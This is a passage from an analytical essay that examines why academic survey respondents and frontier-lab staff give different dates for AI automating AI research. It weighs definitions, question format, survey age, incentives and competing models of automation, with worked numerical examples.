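The first four changes remove at least 29 years, which is more than the smallest possible gap. The first three already bring the authors' date to 2028, leaving no gap for the answer format to explain. But 2028 is their date for fine-tuning a model, which neither OpenAI nor Clark was forecasting. The paper task is closer to OpenAI's supervised researcher, and it leaves a gap of 14 years.

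The effect of different work also depends on the order of the changes, and neither order is more correct. Asking for fixed probabilities shortened the wait for HLMI from 24 years to 17, or by 29%. If it shortens other forecasts by the same proportion, the paper task moves from 2042 to about 2036, and an occupation date of 2050 moves to 2042. Switching from the occupation to the paper task therefore removes eight years if the work changes before the question format, but only about six if it changes after.

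The size of the gap also depends on where the occupation's date falls between 2050 and 2116. The next table tries three possible dates.

| Assumed date for the occupation | Gap to 2028 | Years removed by the paper task, if work changes first | Years removed by the paper task, if format changes first | Years left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 22 | 8 (36%) | 6 (26%) | 8 |
| 2060 | 32 | 18 (56%) | 13 (40%) | 8 |
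| 2080 | 52 | 38 (73%) | 27 (52%) | 8 |

Different work could therefore explain from a quarter to three quarters of the gap. The number of years left over is the same in every row because it depends only on the date for the paper task.

Even these shares may be too high, because both the work and the wording change, with the wording going from a job to a task. If the job wording made the date for AI researchers later by even an eighth of the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, that alone would account for the minimum eight years.

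The age of the survey is the hardest thing to correct for. AI Impacts first asked about fine-tuning, replication and paper-writing in 2023, so of the four items, only the occupation of AI researcher has earlier forecasts to compare with. Authors surveyed in 2023 expected machines to replace AI researchers earlier than authors surveyed in 2016 did, although they gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople. Adding more conferences to the survey did not cause the large shift between 2022 and 2023, since authors at the new venues and the original two gave dates for AI researchers less than half a year apart.

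If the date for the paper task kept moving earlier at the average rate for tasks, about one year every 14 months, it would be two or three years earlier by late 2026. After both changes, the gap would be about six years. If the paper task's date moved as fast as the occupation's date did, no gap would remain.

### Explanations that don't depend on the definition

Field's participants suggested that lab staff and academics would disagree even if they had the same work in mind, because of selection, first-hand experience, commercial incentives or academic norms. Each of these should have some detectable effect on the data.

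If selection explains the gap, academics who later join labs should already expect early automation before they move. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could eventually test this by surveying the same people before and after they change jobs. For now, the closest evidence is the mixed views of the four former lab scientists in the study by Field and colleagues. Those views would fit selection if doubters are more likely to leave, or experience if people become less sure once they lose access to the newest models, but four people are too few to tell which.

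First-hand experience probably does differ between lab researchers and academics. Toner and colleagues point out that lab researchers know their own models well enough to choose suitable tasks for them, and that the companies build and test those models partly on AI research. At their workshop, one lab employee described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. An academic with the same model might get much less out of it.

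But Clark writes that his forecast rests primarily on public information, such as papers and released products, and academics can read the same papers. He also mentions that most of the people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI, which may have affected how he read the evidence. A better test would be to ask lab staff how much they expect AI to speed up progress over the next six months, one of the survey questions that Chan and colleagues propose. If labs asked it regularly and published the answers, anyone could check whether people close to the models forecast better.

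The evidence on commercial incentives is mixed. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic, which investors valued at almost $1 trillion, warned about self-improving AI while preparing to go public. But Anthropic's post also urged an industry-wide pause, which would presumably cost the company money. Field's interviews were anonymous, so the lab scientists had little to gain by exaggerating, and most still saw a clear path to automated research. Incentives could have shaped what they sincerely believe, though, since people who own shares in a company have reasons to think well of its prospects.

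The same reasoning applies to academic norms. AI Impacts told respondents it would anonymize the results, so fear of looking like a crackpot shouldn't have led them to give later dates. If universities gradually teach people to be skeptical, respondents with more time in the field might give later dates for HLMI, but Grace and colleagues found no significant effect. That comparison covered only about 200 people and included company researchers.

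Norms might instead stop academics from finding out what their colleagues think. When AI Impacts asked authors how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet in the raw answers Adamczewski published, the middle 70% of respondents gave estimates of 7 to 50 years for when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%. That 43-year range, among people who read the same definition in the same format, is wider than most estimates of the gap between academics and labs.

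### Whose forecasts have held up

The survey respondents' forecasts for the more mechanical milestones already look too late. They gave a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune an open model by 2028. Clark cites PostTrainBench, in which agents train small open models to do better on chosen benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by the models' own developers. The survey question required only an improvement, so AI had probably reached this milestone about two years earlier than forecast.

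The survey's date for replicating a paper was 2035. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where an agent reruns a published paper's code and answers questions about the results, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Although this is easier than the survey task, because the agent receives the original code and the survey question specified only the study, 2035 now looks too late.

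Lab staff have a much thinner record. OpenAI declared its intern milestone reached on schedule, but by its own measurements. Clark's forecast has not yet come due, and a miss would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose an observer thinks Clark's odds are as likely to be right as a rival forecast that gives his event a 5% chance by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without it, the observer's confidence in Clark's forecast should fall from 50% to about 30%, because Clark himself gave a 40% chance of that outcome:

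(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The forecasting errors are also weak evidence about the milestones that matter most here, because fine-tuning and replication are mainly implementation. Someone whose forecast for fine-tuning was two years late could still be right about when AI will choose good research questions.

### The case that the gap is mostly verbal

Clark's essay is some of the best evidence for the view that the two groups mean different things. He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and concludes that it is mostly like building with Lego. He describes most progress as incremental, as Anthropic does in its later essay. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but thinks it may not need to.

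Clark's evidence mostly concerns coding, reproducing papers, fine-tuning and making programs run faster. He concludes that AI can already automate much or all of AI *engineering*, and that it is "not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate". A professor could agree with all of that and still give a date of 2060 for the occupation. For fine-tuning, the milestone closest to his evidence, the authors' date was 2028.

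Definitions also change as people repeat forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes HLMI in the AI Impacts survey as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, but the survey asked about *every* task. If forecasting specialists can confuse the two, a lab scientist who hears that academics expect human-level AI in 2047 probably has little idea what that date refers to.

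The weakness of this case is that Clark's forecast covers the whole loop, with no people in it. He thinks engineering and more compute could be enough to produce the next frontier model. Someone who thinks the next model will need a new idea disagrees with him about how AI progresses, even if they agree on which work to call engineering.

### The case for a real disagreement about ideas

Clark says he doesn't expect full automation in 2027 because AI research needs some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects the reason to be a fundamental deficiency in current methods that people will have to fix. So his 60% is roughly the probability he gives to current methods being good enough.

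Disagreement about whether current methods are enough can move a forecast by a decade. Suppose two people agree that automated research will arrive by the end of 2028 if they are, and that otherwise it will take a human breakthrough, equally likely to come at any time in the following 30 years. Someone who gives current methods a 60% chance has a median date before the end of 2028. At 40%, the median is the end of 2033, and at 20% it is early 2040. The adjusted date of about 2036 for the paper task would correspond to a chance of roughly one third. The assumptions are invented, but the example shows that two groups' dates can differ by eight years without the groups having wildly different views of AI.

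Evidence about ideas is harder to find than evidence about code. Clark cites a team of mathematicians who used a Gemini model on about 700 problems left by Paul Erdős. They obtained 13 solutions and considered one interesting. Clark takes this as a tentative sign of creativity, but notes that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to AI.

The two sides could also disagree about how much rare ideas matter. Suppose routine improvements double the efficiency of training every year, and one major new idea every five years multiplies it by ten. Over five years, the routine work gives a factor of 32 and the new idea a factor of 10, for a total of 320. On a logarithmic scale, the routine work accounts for about 60% of the progress. An AI system that could do only the routine work, at the speed of today's human researchers, would improve its successors at about 60% of the current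 pace. Clark accepts that AI without new insights would advance more slowly, though faster routine work could make up the difference.

Research taste may be even harder to automate than creativity because feedback is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and can wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble with this sort of judgment. Nobody knows how quickly training could fix the problem, and the surveyed authors have no special evidence about it.

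Toner and colleagues suggest that a lab could report what share of its experimental compute goes to experiments that AI, rather than people, designed. A rising share would show that managers trust AI's taste enough to give its experiments scarce compute. It would be better evidence than the share of code that AI writes, though managers can trust a system too much.

### Why the same evidence supports both sides

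At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works. The table lists those models, with an inference about when someone who held each would probably expect the occupation of AI researcher to be automated.

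| Model | What happens as AI takes over tasks | Likely date for the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way | Soon after the tasks |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but its capabilities level off early | Uncertain, since AI might stop short of the hardest tasks |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks but can't do others, such as devising new research programs | Late or never |
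| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Late, even if AI soon does all of today's tasks |

The dates run from 2028 for fine-tuning to at least 2050 for the occupation of AI researcher, which is roughly the pattern that Amdahl's law or an expanding pie would produce. Someone who expects an explosion would put those dates much closer together. OpenAI could meet its 2028 target under any of the four models, because the target allows people to supervise. So the same professor could believe OpenAI will meet its target and still expect people to work as AI researchers in 2060.

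Toner and colleagues also found that both groups could explain away evidence against their views. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one person concludes that its general intelligence is limited, while another blames poor software that developers will soon replace. If AI takes over more research tasks, one person expects this to speed up the automation of the rest, while another replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

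Better measurements would narrow some of these disagreements, but there are few measurements of the work in dispute. Toner and colleagues rank research work in four steps, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They knew of benchmarks for the lower two and none for the upper two, so most of the data concern work that lab staff and academics already expect AI to do. They suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each step to the next, which could give some warning before it reaches the top.

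### An estimate

Different work most likely explains about half of the gap between OpenAI's 2028 target and the authors' date for automating the occupation of AI researcher, though anything from a quarter to three quarters is plausible. If lab staff and academics used the same definition, a gap of about five to twenty years would probably remain, with ten as a reasonable central guess. The five-year figure comes from the paper task, adjusted for format and the survey's age. The ten-year figure matches the gap between Epoch AI's forecasters and the authors on HLMI.

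Confidence in that range is only about 60%. If the authors' forecast date for the occupation has kept falling as fast as it did between 2022 and 2023, the remaining gap could be close to zero. If the date was 2080 in 2023 and has hardly moved since, the gap under a definition that allows no human involvement could be well over twenty years.

AI Impacts measured the authors' dates for the three research tasks, the effect of the answer format on HLMI forecasts, and the changes between survey waves. The other claims are inferences: that OpenAI's automated researcher resembles the paper task, that the format effect carries over to questions about AI research, and that Clark's odds are typical of people at frontier labs. The last inference is the weakest because Clark is one person, and an executive rather than a working researcher.
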